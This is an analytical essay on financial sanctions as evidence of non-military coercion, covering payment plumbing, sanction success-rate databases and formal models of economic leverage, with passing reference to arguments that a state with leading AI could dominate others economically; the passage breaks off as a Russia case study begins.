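# Financial sanctions as evidence on coercion without physical force

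## How financial sanctions work and what they are asked to prove

Financial sanctions are legal bans that stop a government, bank, company or person from using banks, currencies, payment networks or assets abroad. Governments impose them to punish, to signal disapproval or to drain an enemy's funds, but the most debated purpose is coercion, which means using harm or the threat of it to make a government change a policy it would otherwise keep. Some of the heaviest sanctions of recent decades have targeted Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have industry, weapons or natural resources of their own.

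Those cases bear on whether a state that controls the world's money can make an industrial state obey without physical force. Some arguments about advanced AI depend on this being possible. In these arguments, the country with the best AI could pull so far ahead that it would dominate the others through economic and financial pressure without fighting a war. Nobody has yet seen such a lead, but there is already a financial leader, meaning a state or coalition whose currency, banks and payment networks other states depend on. That leader (the United States, usually with Europe) has a long record of cutting other states off.

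### How a dollar payment travels

A bank in Mumbai that wants to pay someone in dollars normally does so from an account at another bank, often one in New York. Bankers call this correspondent banking. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a central-bank body at the Bank for International Settlements, defines it in *Correspondent banking* (2016) as an arrangement in which one bank holds deposits owned by other banks and provides payment services to them.

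Take an invented sale. An Indian refiner buys one million barrels of crude oil at $70 a barrel from an exporter in a country that is not yet under sanctions. The refiner's bank has $500 million on account with one New York bank, and the exporter's bank has $200 million with another. The $70 million then travels like this:

1. The refiner's bank takes $70 million from the refiner's account.
2. It sends a message to its New York correspondent with an order to pay the exporter's bank.
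3. The correspondent cuts the refiner's bank's balance from $500 million to $430 million.
4. The correspondent passes $70 million through a payment system to the New York bank that serves the exporter's bank.
5. That second New York bank raises the exporter's bank's balance from $200 million to $270 million, and sends a message to say so.
6. The exporter's bank adds $70 million to the exporter's account.

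Two balances in New York have changed and two banks abroad have adjusted their own books to match, but no dollars have left the United States. If both foreign banks had used the same New York bank, the transfer would have been two entries in that bank's ledger, with no need for the payment system. A sale in euros works the same way, except that banks in the euro area keep the accounts and the European Union writes the rules.

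Banks send payment messages and move the money through separate systems. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that links more than 11,000 institutions, carries most of the messages. Settlement, the step that moves the money, takes place in the accounts of correspondent banks and in the payment systems between them. One of the main systems for large dollar payments is CHIPS, a private network that The Clearing House runs in the United States. By The Clearing House's count, CHIPS had 42 participants in 2025 and settled about $2 trillion on an average business day. A large share of the world's dollar traffic therefore passes through a few dozen institutions, all of them subject to American law.

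### Where each sanction interrupts the payment

An asset freeze blocks the use of money already in an account. Suppose the United States freezes the assets of the exporter's bank after the oil money has arrived. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most American sanctions, distinguishes this from seizure. The exporter's bank keeps legal title to its $270 million, but nobody may transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in the money without OFAC's permission. The New York bank must report the frozen property within ten business days. A further $70 million on its way to the exporter's bank would also be frozen in New York, so the refiner would have paid but the exporter would have received nothing it could spend.

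Mathieu Gex and Marie-Aline Vives of the Banque de France explain in *Sanctions against Russia* (2022) that a bank is removed from SWIFT by deleting its identification code from the register, after which it can neither send nor receive messages on the network. The $270 million is still there and usable in principle, but the exporter's bank has to give its orders some other way. Gex and Vives describe the manual alternatives as slower and more cumbersome, partly because every bank along the chain has to adopt the same one. If the exporter's bank borrows a partner bank's connection, the partner may itself be in breach. These obstacles are a serious nuisance for a bank that handles thousands of payments a day, but much less of one for a state oil company that needs thirty large payments a month.

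Swift describes itself as only a messaging provider, with no control over the underlying transactions and no authority to decide on sanctions. As a Belgian company it follows EU regulations, and on that basis it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, reconnected many of them in 2016, and disconnected Russian and Belarusian banks from 2022. In July 2025 the EU widened its ban on messaging services for certain Russian banks into a ban on all transactions with them, which suggests that cutting off the messages had not stopped all payments.

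A ban on correspondent accounts removes the account but, unlike a freeze, allows the balance to be returned. OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* describes a public list of foreign banks for which American banks may not open or keep such accounts, or may do so only under strict conditions. Under the federal rule on closing the accounts, as republished by the site CustomsMobile, the American bank may send whatever is left to an account that the foreign bank holds outside the United States. In the example, the exporter's bank would get its $270 million out but lose its way of receiving the next $70 million. A freeze therefore does the most harm to a state with large savings abroad, while an account ban does the most harm to one that depends on each month's sales.

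All of these tools depend on the payment passing through New York, Belgium or some other place under the sanctioning side's law. The refiner could instead pay in rupees into an account that the exporter's bank holds in Mumbai, leaving no entry at an American bank to block. Secondary sanctions, which penalise firms and banks in third countries that deal with the target, are meant for this case. According to OpenSanctions, an open database of sanctions lists, a foreign bank is usually penalised for knowingly handling significant transactions for sanctioned persons. The Iranian sanctions regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, then direct the Treasury to restrict or prohibit that bank's correspondent account in the United States.

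The threat works because the bank has other business to lose. If the refiner's bank earns a fee of 0.1 percent on the oil payment, it makes $70,000. It has to weigh that fee against the $430 million in New York and every dollar payment that its other customers will want to make next year. Most banks with much dollar business would refuse the exporter as a customer. A small bank with no dollar business does not face this loss and may accept. Some banks withdraw without being ordered to. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures found that correspondent banks were cutting off customers and whole jurisdictions whose risks did not justify the cost of checking them, and that dollar business was concentrating in American banks as others left it.

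### Why the United States and Europe can do this

The standard explanation comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) focuses on the shape of the network. Earlier writers on economic power had looked mainly at the size of a country's market, or at how much one country relied on another for some good. Payment networks grow around hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the network that everyone else already uses, and each newcomer makes the hub more attractive to the next. Eventually, no bank can practically leave on its own.

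European and American banks built SWIFT in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to the New York bank that later became Citibank. They escaped that dependence, but they also created a hub that governments could use, without setting out to do so. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 1997 the European Commission was describing it as a monopoly.

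Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state can use a hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell, is the ability to see what passes through the hub. In 1992 SWIFT refused anti-money-laundering officials' requests for its data. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury served it with subpoenas, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. For years it secretly supplied the Treasury with records of transfers. The chokepoint effect is the ability to bar others from the hub or penalise them for using it. For example, in 2012 the EU, under heavy American pressure, ordered SWIFT to drop Iranian banks.

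Correspondent banks do not always know whose payments they are handling. A bank can send the details of a payment directly to the receiving bank and send the settlement order separately through the correspondents. Until message standards changed in 2009, the settlement order did not have to name the customers at either end, so a New York bank might not know that it was handling an oil payment. Even now, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures thinks it almost impossible for an intermediary bank to detect a sender determined to falsify the details.

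Farrell and Newman argue that having the hub on its territory is also not enough for a state. The state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, and where several states share jurisdiction, they may have to agree. Farrell and Newman doubt that either Washington or Brussels could easily have forced SWIFT to act in 2012 without the other's help. Events in 2018 count somewhat against the need for agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran that year, and SWIFT suspended certain Iranian banks even though the EU opposed renewed restrictions. SWIFT says it did this for the stability of the financial system, while Farrell and Newman read it as a response to the threat of American sanctions. If they are right, a hub whose members all need dollars will tend to follow Washington even when its own regulator objects.

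Other scholars expect this sort of power to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman are answering, argued that networks have several possible hubs, that dependence usually runs in both directions and that gaps in the network fill in over time. Farrell and Newman concede that networks may change in the longer term, so the disagreement is about how fast. China's cross-border payment system is a reason to take that question seriously. According to FXC Intelligence (2026), it had 1,791 participants by the end of March 2026, though only 194 of them were direct participants.

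Farrell and Newman's cases establish that the states in control of a hub can watch others and impose costs on them. Their further claim that such states can "compel policy change" needs its own evidence. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of sanctions, uses more modest wording in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), where he defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". A party with a bargaining advantage may get better terms, or may still get no deal.

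### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that sanctions work, or do not, may have any of four results in mind.

*Economic damage* is the income or output that the target loses because of the sanctions. Suppose the exporter, shut out of New York, finds a buyer who will pay by an awkward route but wants $10 off each barrel. The exporter loses $10 million on its million-barrel cargo. This loss can be measured roughly by estimating what the price would have been without sanctions.

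*Weaker military capacity* means fewer or worse weapons and soldiers than the government would otherwise have had. The lost $10 million may not reduce military capacity at all, because the government can cut spending on roads and pensions instead of shell factories. A small loss can also do great military harm if the missing money or blocked payment was for a component that nobody else sells.

*A changed policy* means that the government gives up something it would otherwise have kept, such as a weapons programme or a war. To do so, it must want relief from the sanctions more than it wants the policy, and believe that relief will follow. Sanctions can therefore do severe damage without changing a policy if the government thinks its survival depends on that policy, or expects the sanctions to stay whatever it does.

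*Domination* means lasting obedience on any question the leader chooses, including the target's weapons and who governs it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A government that gives up one programme in return for sanctions relief is far from dominated, because it still has its army and police and can refuse the next demand.

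Evidence that sanctions cause damage is weak evidence that they coerce, and evidence of coercion is weak evidence of domination. A fall in output shows damage. Showing coercion also requires a concession and some reason to think the government would not have made it anyway. Even separate concessions from a dozen governments would not amount to domination unless the state leading the sanctions could have obtained whatever else it asked for.

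### Why sanctions are the nearest test, and how they can mislead

Older precedents mix finance with war. Before 1914, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and London was the centre of trade finance and insurance. Drawing on historians, Farrell and Newman write that British planners worked out how to use this position to wreck an enemy's economy as part of a war. Ordinary trade disputes involve little force, but the pressure is too mild to be much evidence about an extreme case. Sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea combine severe financial pressure with long periods in which the sanctioning side did not attack the target. They are the closest modern precedent for the situation that the AI arguments describe.

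Evidence from financial sanctions could mislead because sanctioning governments hold back to spare themselves. If the United States and the EU blocked every payment for an exporter's oil and the oil stayed in the ground, prices would rise for all importers, including the sanctioning countries. In March 2022, while still buying Russian oil and gas, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks but left the others connected. It was still disconnecting more banks in 2025. A target's survival under partial sanctions is therefore poor evidence about what complete sanctions would do, or what a leader able to withstand their economic effects could achieve.

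The record of full sanctions also overrepresents governments that had already decided to endure them, because governments willing to give way tend to do so when threatened, before sanctions start. This makes financial pressure look weaker than it is across all disputes. The distortion matters less for claims about domination, because a leader who wants to dominate everyone must also overcome the stubborn governments that the record overrepresents.

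Judging the record of financial sanctions starts with choosing what counts as success. The next steps are to estimate how exposed the target is to a cut-off, measure the damage and identify how the target has evaded the sanctions. These steps have to come before asking whether sanctions caused a given concession and how much of the credit belongs to military force. North Korea shows what happens when a target is almost fully isolated, and China shows what changes when the target can retaliate. The application to a leader with advanced AI comes last because it depends on which of the earlier findings would still hold with a much larger lead.

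## Choosing a measure of success: what the databases show

In late 1979 the United States froze Iran's assets after militants in Tehran took the staff of the American embassy hostage. Iran eventually let the hostages go. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts the case as a success for sanctions. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) counts it as a failure. On that reading, Iran coerced the United States, which got the hostages back only by ending the sanctions, freezing the deposed shah's assets and barring American firms from making claims against Iran.

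The two sides broadly agree on what happened but disagree about what should count as success. Depending on the definition, the success rate of twentieth-century sanctions is about one in three or about one in twenty.

### How the standard database scores a case

In work from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 disputes that began between 1914 and 2000. Some disputes had several targets or distinct phases, which gives 204 observations. The researchers give each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two marks and count a product of 9 or more as a success.

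Since neither mark can go above 4, a case needs at least a 3 on both to pass. The hostage case scores 12, with 4 for the outcome and 3 for the contribution. A case with 4 for the outcome and 2 for the contribution scores 8 and fails. It is not entirely clear how much credit a 3 for contribution implies, because the chapter on method calls it "substantial" and the concluding chapter calls it "modest".

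| What the sanctioning side wanted | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest policy change, such as the release of a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A new government, or democratic elections | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military campaign | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as the surrender of territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
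| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The sanctioning side got at least part of what it wanted in 54 percent of observations (about 110), whatever the cause. In roughly 40 of these, Hufbauer and colleagues gave sanctions little or no credit. The difference between 54 and 34 percent depends on their judgement of why a government acted as it did, informed by other scholars' accounts of each case.

Success depends heavily on the size of the demand. Half of the modest demands succeeded, compared with fewer than a third of the others. Sanctions did worst in the category closest to stopping a war, where Hufbauer and colleagues find no success since the 1960s. Modest demands may also have become harder to win. An update to 2014 in Cato Unbound, a Cato Institute online magazine, uses the same scale and lists 7 successes in 11 modest cases up to 1969 and 16 in 35 after that.

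In the database, financial measures on their own succeeded in 19 of 53 observations (36 percent), against 10 of 40 (25 percent) for trade measures on their own. But in most of the financial cases, the sanctioning government had cut its own economic aid. The targets were also weaker than average and on better terms with the government that sanctioned them. A poor ally that loses its aid is in a very different position from a hostile state that loses its correspondent banks, so I would not apply the 36 percent rate to Russia or Iran.

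*Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the scholarly consensus on the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones. It defines success as "some meaningful behavioral change", so sanctions can count as successful even if the target does not give the sanctioning side what it asked for.

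### Pape's recount

Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, went back through the 1990 edition of the same database, which had 115 cases and 40 claimed successes. He asked whether sanctions could achieve political goals independently of force, and he set three conditions. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them had to come before the concession, and there had to be no more credible explanation for it. His results for the 40 cases were these:

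| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Rhodesia, 1965–79 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Egypt, 1956 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 | Copper prices in Chile, 1965 |
| The evidence cannot settle the cause | 3 | Lesotho, 1982 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea, 1975 |

The 18 cases of force divide into six military defeats, seven retreats under military threat and five coups with foreign backing. The 1990 edition had counted the princely state of Hyderabad as a success for sanctions, for example, although Indian troops conquered it in four days in 1948. Rhodesia is a harder case because its white minority government gave way after fourteen years of sanctions. Pape points out that the sanctions had little effect for the first ten years. The government sought terms after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet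 and Chinese arms.

The five successes Pape counts are small. The Soviet Union, the only large hostile state among the five targets, released six British prisoners in 1933. Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel, El Salvador agreed not to free three convicted murderers, and South Korea gave up plans to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant from France. Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed the border, though Pape regards the Nepal case as mainly a domestic crisis over democracy.

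Five successes in 115 cases is 4 percent. Pape also gives a rate of 6 percent, after removing cases he thinks never belonged in the database. He seems to have made a subtraction error. He subtracts ten wartime cases, fifteen trade disputes or embargoes and five duplicates from 115 to get 85. But the 1990 results have 120 entries, so the 115 already excludes the duplicates and the remainder should be 90. Five in 90 still rounds to 6 percent.

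Pape's count depends more on his judgements about motive. In 1956 Britain and France abandoned their attack on Egypt under American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat. Pape credits the Soviet threat, citing evidence from the time about the British prime minister's fears. A historian who gave more weight to the American pressure would return that case to the successes. Even so, the most generous reading of his table, which adds the three unsettled cases and the four trade disputes in which the target gave way, gives only 12 successes in 115 cases, or about 10 percent.

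Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the database, joined the debate in the journal that had published the article, and Pape replied in 1998 with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Neither side's headline figure changed much, and the 2007 edition by Elliott and her co-authors again reported 34 percent. They argue there that a case can count as a success even if sanctions did not determine the outcome, since governments usually combine them with diplomacy, covert action or force, and that sanctions were often a necessary part of the campaign. Pape had already responded to this argument in 1997. He grants that economic pressure can make force more effective, but he sees no reason to infer that the pressure would have worked alone.

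Pape asks the right question for a reader who wants to know what finance can do without force. But his rule is harsh, because it gives sanctions no credit for a concession that force would have been enough to explain, even if the target was weighing both. I would treat his rate as close to a lower bound and the 34 percent as an upper bound.

The two sides also disagree about whether more damage produces more concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues find that successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of its national income on average and failed ones 1.6 percent. Pape finds no statistically significant relationship. Part of the reason is that the 1990 edition counts Iran in 1951, Rhodesia and Suriname, which lost between 8 and 14 percent, as successes, while Pape classifies them as cases of force. The treatment of Iraq after 1990 widens the difference. Iraq lost 48 percent of its national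 income for over five years without yielding. Pape relies heavily on this case, while Hufbauer and colleagues exclude it from their averages as an outlier.

His own comparison contains another counting error. Among the 8 cases with the heaviest losses he finds one success and one unsettled case, and among the other 77 he finds three successes and two unsettled cases. That makes four successes, but he counts five in total, and the missing one belongs in the larger group. The corrected rates, with unsettled cases counted as successes, are 25 percent for heavy losses and 8 percent for lighter ones. The gap looks large, but the 25 percent comes from only two cases, Lesotho and Nepal, both small landlocked countries surrounded or nearly surrounded by the state that put economic pressure on them.

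### Targets that yield at the threat

Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss many of the governments that gave way at the threat.

Suppose a financial leader threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Thirty give in at once. Of the seventy that refuse, the leader quietly drops its threat against twenty and imposes sanctions on fifty, ten of which later give in. Financial pressure has worked in 40 of 100 cases. Someone who counts only imposed sanctions finds 10 successes in 50, or 20 percent, which is half the true rate. Someone who also counts the thirty quick concessions but misses the twenty dropped threats finds 40 successes in 80, or 50 percent, which is too high.

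The 2007 edition shows a trace of the effect. When Hufbauer and colleagues sort their 204 observations by type of sanction, the categories add up to only 193, with 61 successes. The number missing, eleven, matches the number of cases in which the sanctioning side made a threat and never carried it out. By subtraction, nine of those eleven were successes, compared with 32 percent of sanctions that took effect. I would not put much weight on nine in eleven, since threats that worked are probably easier to find than threats a government made in private and dropped. Hufbauer and colleagues say they may have missed private threats.

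Newer databases only partly solve this problem. Political scientists built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data to record threats as well as sanctions, which addresses the problem directly, but only for public threats. The Global Sanctions Data Base tracks sanctions of every type since 1950 and is more useful for studying how sanctions affect trade than for measuring what threats achieve.

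The relevant rate depends on the target. The 40 percent in the example is the right figure for guessing how a government will respond to a new threat. Russia, Iran and North Korea have all refused to yield to threats, so the 20 percent is the better guide to how they will respond to further pressure. A leader with more financial power might well get some governments to yield to a threat they would otherwise have refused, but no one could tell how many from a record of imposed sanctions.

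### Why adversaries concede less

Even among imposed sanctions, targets give way more often when they were on good terms with the country imposing them. Hufbauer and colleagues report success in 46 percent of observations where prior relations were cordial, 33 percent where they were neutral, and 19 percent where they were antagonistic.

Drezner's 1999 explanation depends on what the two governments expect from each other in future. Suppose sanctions cost a government $10 billion and the programme in dispute is worth $6 billion to it. If the demand comes from an ally, the government gives up the programme and is $4 billion better off. If the same demand comes from an adversary, the government must also consider future disputes, because conceding may strengthen its opponent and may suggest that it will yield to further demands. If it puts that loss at $5 billion, conceding costs $11 billion,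 which is more than the sanctions cost, so it holds out.

The sanctioning government makes a similar calculation about the future, which makes it more willing to sanction adversaries and to accept losses of its own. Governments are therefore most eager to use sanctions where they are least likely to win concessions. The argument also poses a problem for any attempt at domination, because the more a target expects a first demand to lead to others, the more it has to lose by granting it.

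The 19 percent success rate for antagonistic targets still overstates what financial sanctions achieve without force, because seven of the nine successes involved military force or the threat of it. Four of the seven come from the Second World War, because the database lists Germany and Japan separately and gives each two goals. The others include Libya, which the United States bombed, and Iraq, where American and allied aircraft enforced no-fly zones.

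### Sanctions that constrain or signal

Many sanctions were never likely to change a policy, and some of the governments that imposed them knew it. Sanctions can also constrain a target by denying it money or parts it needs, or signal disapproval to the target, allies and voters at home. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States imposed mild sanctions on China. Officials thought Beijing was unlikely to change course, but the American public wanted a response. On the scale in Cato Unbound, satisfying that public does not count as a foreign policy success.

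In an article on the sanctions debate, Baldwin, a political scientist then at Columbia University, asks why policymakers keep using sanctions while scholars keep denying their value. One of his explanations is that the two groups are talking about different things. According to Pape, Baldwin has also argued that a sanction partly succeeds if it makes the target worse off for its defiance. Pape objects that no sanction could fail by this definition, which seems right if the question is whether sanctions coerce. Baldwin's complaint that critics may judge sanctions by a double standard has more force. The National Research Council's *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (2000) sets this complaint against Pape's pessimism. Military threats often fail too, and a success rate of 5 percent would look different beside a comparable figure for other tools. Pape says that he has not made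 that comparison.

Constraint needs its own measure, such as the change in military production. Hufbauer and colleagues count it as a success. They credit the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s with keeping Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they score this as a success. He was short of money and spent what he had on police and palaces. But he never accepted the demand in a way that would bind him once the money returned, and he kept up the pretence of having the weapons until the end. Removing the whole category of military weakening from the database raises the overall success rate only from 34 to 35 percent. The removal matters more for hostile states, since most of the category's successes there come from wars.

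### A starting estimate for a large hostile state

Hufbauer and colleagues would probably classify a demand that a hostile state withdraw from a war under minor military campaigns, where the success rate is 21 percent, or under other major changes, where it is 30 percent. Both rates are zero for targets on antagonistic terms with the sanctioning side, and the rate for other major changes is 9 percent when the target is an autocracy. A demand to give up nuclear weapons falls under military weakening, where antagonistic targets gave way in 40 percent of observations, but that figure comes largely from the two world wars, Libya and Iraq.

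These groups are too small to use separately, so it is better to combine all the antagonistic targets. There are about 47 observations, with nine successes, seven of which involved force. The other two successes are 4 percent of the observations, very close to Pape's 4 to 6 percent for targets of every kind. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both figures draw on many of the same cases.

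I would therefore start at about 5 percent for the chance that financial sanctions, without force, get a large hostile state to make a major concession. The usual statistical margin around two successes in 47 observations would run from about 1 to 14 percent if the observations were independent, but one war supplies four of them, so the real margin is wider. Anyone who thinks sanctions deserve full credit in the cases that involved force could argue for 19 percent.

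The typical sanctioning side in the database had an economy about 105 times as large as its target's, a far greater advantage than Russia's sanctioners have. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to expect less from sanctions against very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile and autocratic, which suggests an estimate below 5 percent. But the sanctions in the database were often half-hearted, and a more complete cut-off might do better. Their statistical model, which includes the target's economic losses, its type of government and its earlier relations with the sanctioning side, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in outcomes, too little to determine which adjustment should be larger.

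With so few successes, a single well-documented case can noticeably change the estimate. CNAS treats the financial sanctions that preceded the 2015 Iranian nuclear agreement as a success. If that is correct, and force played no part, the count rises from 2 in 47 to 3 in 48, and the rate from 4 to 6 percent.

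## Estimating how much a financial cut-off can hurt

Past success rates average over targets that depended on the sanctioning side to very different degrees. A government considering a threat against a particular country needs to know, before it acts, how much a cut-off would hurt that country.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) begin with a foreign bank threatened with secondary sanctions. The bank complies if obeying costs it less than losing access to American suppliers. If it makes $50 million a year from dollar business, it will accept a demand that costs it $40 million a year and refuse one that costs $60 million. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the Micro-Power of the leader, the country making the threat. The leader can raise the limit by threatening to withdraw several things at once, such as dollar payments and advanced chips, in response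 to a single act of defiance.

### Three numbers and a formula

To put a figure on the ceiling for a whole country, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, adapt a standard formula from trade economics. A simplified version needs three numbers:

- The exposure share, s, is the fraction of the target's spending on a service that goes to suppliers the leader controls.
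- The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers switch suppliers. With σ = 2, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price makes buyers cut their purchases from it by about 2 percent relative to the others.
- The cost share, β, is the service's share of the target's total costs. (Clayton and colleagues use the letter β for something else.)

The method combines all the suppliers' prices into a single price for the service, P. Each supplier contributes one term to a sum that equals P^(1 − σ), and the size of its term is proportional to its share of spending. If the leader withdraws, its term disappears and the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of what it was. Solving for the price gives

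new P = old P × (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

With s = 0.95 and σ = 2, the service becomes 20 times as expensive. Firms respond by using much less of it. Assume that they cut back just enough to keep spending the same fraction β of their costs on it. Their total costs are then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−β/(σ − 1))

The table uses a β of 0.05, the average share of spending that goes to finance in the data Clayton and colleagues use. The results are illustrations and do not describe any real country.

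| Exposure share s | Rise in total costs, σ = 1.2 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 216% | 26% | 5.9% |
| 0.95 | 111% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

The estimate depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value well for finance. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78, a weighted average of published estimates for financial services (1.6) and insurance (2.2), and test values from 1.2 to 6. The estimate also depends on the assumption that firms can cut back on the service when its price rises. If they needed exactly as much as before, a price 20 times higher for a service that makes up 5 percent of costs would raise total costs by 95 percent instead of 16 percent.

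### What the full method finds

The full method gives much smaller losses than the table, mainly because it separates domestic suppliers from foreign ones. In the average country in 2019, finance made up 5 percent of spending, but only 17 percent of that went abroad. Clayton and colleagues define the American coalition as the United States, the euro area and allies such as Japan and Britain. It supplied 78 percent of the foreign part. With these averages, their formula implies that costs rise by about 1.8 percent.

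The simplified formula comes close to this if β counts only finance bought abroad, which is 17 percent of 5 percent, or 0.85 percent of costs. With s = 0.78 and σ = 1.78, the cost rise is then 1.7 percent. A β of 0.05 therefore suits a country that buys nearly all its finance from foreigners, but overstates the damage to one with large domestic banks.

Clayton and colleagues report their results as a loss of firms' profits. In their model a 1 percent rise in costs takes about 4 percent off profits. These are their estimates of what the American coalition could do to six countries by cutting off everything it sells them:

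| Target, 2019 | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total loss of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 32.1% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Singapore | 20.5% | 13.6% | 34.0% |
| Mexico | 17.4% | 8.2% | 25.7% |
| Turkey | 7.6% | 3.0% | 10.6% |
| Russia | 5.9% | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Three quarters of the coalition's power over Russia came from goods and other services. The United States acting alone could have taken only 0.3 percent of Russian profits by withdrawing finance, about a sixth of what the coalition could.

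If profits are a fifth of national income, as one version of the model implies, Russia would have lost about 1.6 percent of its income from the full cut-off and 0.4 percent from the financial part. On this estimate, even the full cut-off would have caused only the average loss that Hufbauer and colleagues found for sanctions that failed.

There are two reasons to think the estimate is too low. The trade data combine payments with insurance and asset management, and Clayton and colleagues suspect that the coalition's share of international payments alone is higher than its share of the combined category. The estimate also covers only what Russia buys from the coalition, so it leaves out the oil and gas that Russia could no longer sell to coalition countries.

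### Why a modest alternative matters so much

In the table of illustrations with σ = 2, reducing the exposure share from 0.95 to 0.80 lowers the target's cost by nearly 8 percentage points. Reducing it by a further 0.30, to 0.50, lowers the cost by only another 5 points. The first alternative supplier helps more than later ones because without it the target would have no substitute.

Clayton and colleagues call the loss of power "enormous" if the coalition's share of finance falls from 90 to 80 percent. By their formula, the coalition would lose about a third of its power at average spending shares, which is a lot for a ten-point change but leaves most of its power in place.

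Clayton and colleagues apply the idea to Russia, where they suppose that the coalition's share of foreign financial services fell from about 93 percent before 2014 to about 84 percent afterwards. They estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved, and suggest that this may partly explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a limited effect. The smaller share accounts for a loss of about a third of the original power, and the rest of the fall comes from Russian firms buying less foreign finance of any kind. The evidence is weak, because the statistical agencies had to estimate many of the figures, and in one of the four data series the coalition's share hardly moves. Clayton and colleagues call it inconclusive.

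Secondary sanctions weaken such alternatives. Suppose a target has moved 15 percent of its payments to banks outside the coalition. If the threat of penalties makes most of those banks drop the target, its exposure share rises from 0.80 back towards 0.95 and the damage nearly doubles. An alternative therefore protects the target only if it can withstand the leader's pressure and take on new business.

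In the model, private firms gain little by leaving the dominant network, so governments, expecting coercion, pay for domestic alternatives. The leading country can discourage this spending by committing to limit its demands, and may keep more power that way than by using it freely.

The leader's position also weakens over time. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is low in the first weeks, when a firm's contracts, software and staff are set up for one bank, and rises as the firm finds other banks. If σ goes from 2 to 5, the cost of losing a 95 percent supplier drops from 16 percent to about 4 percent. Expecting this gives a leader reason to strike suddenly and a target reason to hold out.

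### What the formula leaves out

Clayton and colleagues estimate losses over the medium run, once firms have had time to adjust, but a panic does damage before then. Suppose a bank owes its customers $10 billion in dollar deposits and can access only $1 billion. If a quarter of the depositors ask for their money on the day of the sanctions, the bank fails, even if the cut-off would eventually have added only 1 percent to the country's costs. Depositors may also run on other banks that lent to it.

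Averages also hide bottlenecks. Suppose a factory spends 0.1 percent of its costs on a sensor and buys 95 percent of its sensors from the leader's firms. With σ = 2, the formula gives a cost rise of 0.3 percent if those firms cut it off. But if the other 5 percent are the wrong type to replace the lost sensors, the factory stops. Clayton and colleagues reran their estimates with the economy split into 45 sectors and got broadly similar results, but sectors are still too broad to show a bottleneck in a single component.

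The biggest omission is politics. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade cut-off in which the public will put up with a certain loss before it presses its government to give in. The concession equals half the difference between the pressure on the target and the pressure on the side that imposed the cut-off. Suppose the target normally has 100 units of supply and the cut-off leaves it with 85, while the imposing side's own losses create 3 units of pressure at home. If the target's public tolerates no loss, the pressure on its government is 15 and the concession is worth (15 − 3)/2 = 6. If the public will bear a loss of 10, the same material damage creates only 5 units of pressure and the concession is worth 1.

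The effect of a threat also depends on who must decide whether to comply. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that a leader who coerces firms can exploit the gap between what a firm loses by complying and what the leader gains. A bank deciding whether to drop a customer does not consider the harm to its country, but a government told to end a war has to consider both that harm and its own survival. Maggiori (2026) lists whether this kind of power is effective, and in which dimensions, among the field's fundamental questions. The formula does not answer this question because it measures only the size of the threat.

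### Filling in the numbers: Russia from 2014 to 2021

Before sanctions begin, an analyst can estimate a target's exposure from which currencies it trades in, where it keeps its reserves, how much foreign debt it has to refinance, and which other payment networks it could use. Russia is a good case to practise on because it spent eight years trying to lower its exposure after the 2014 sanctions over Crimea.

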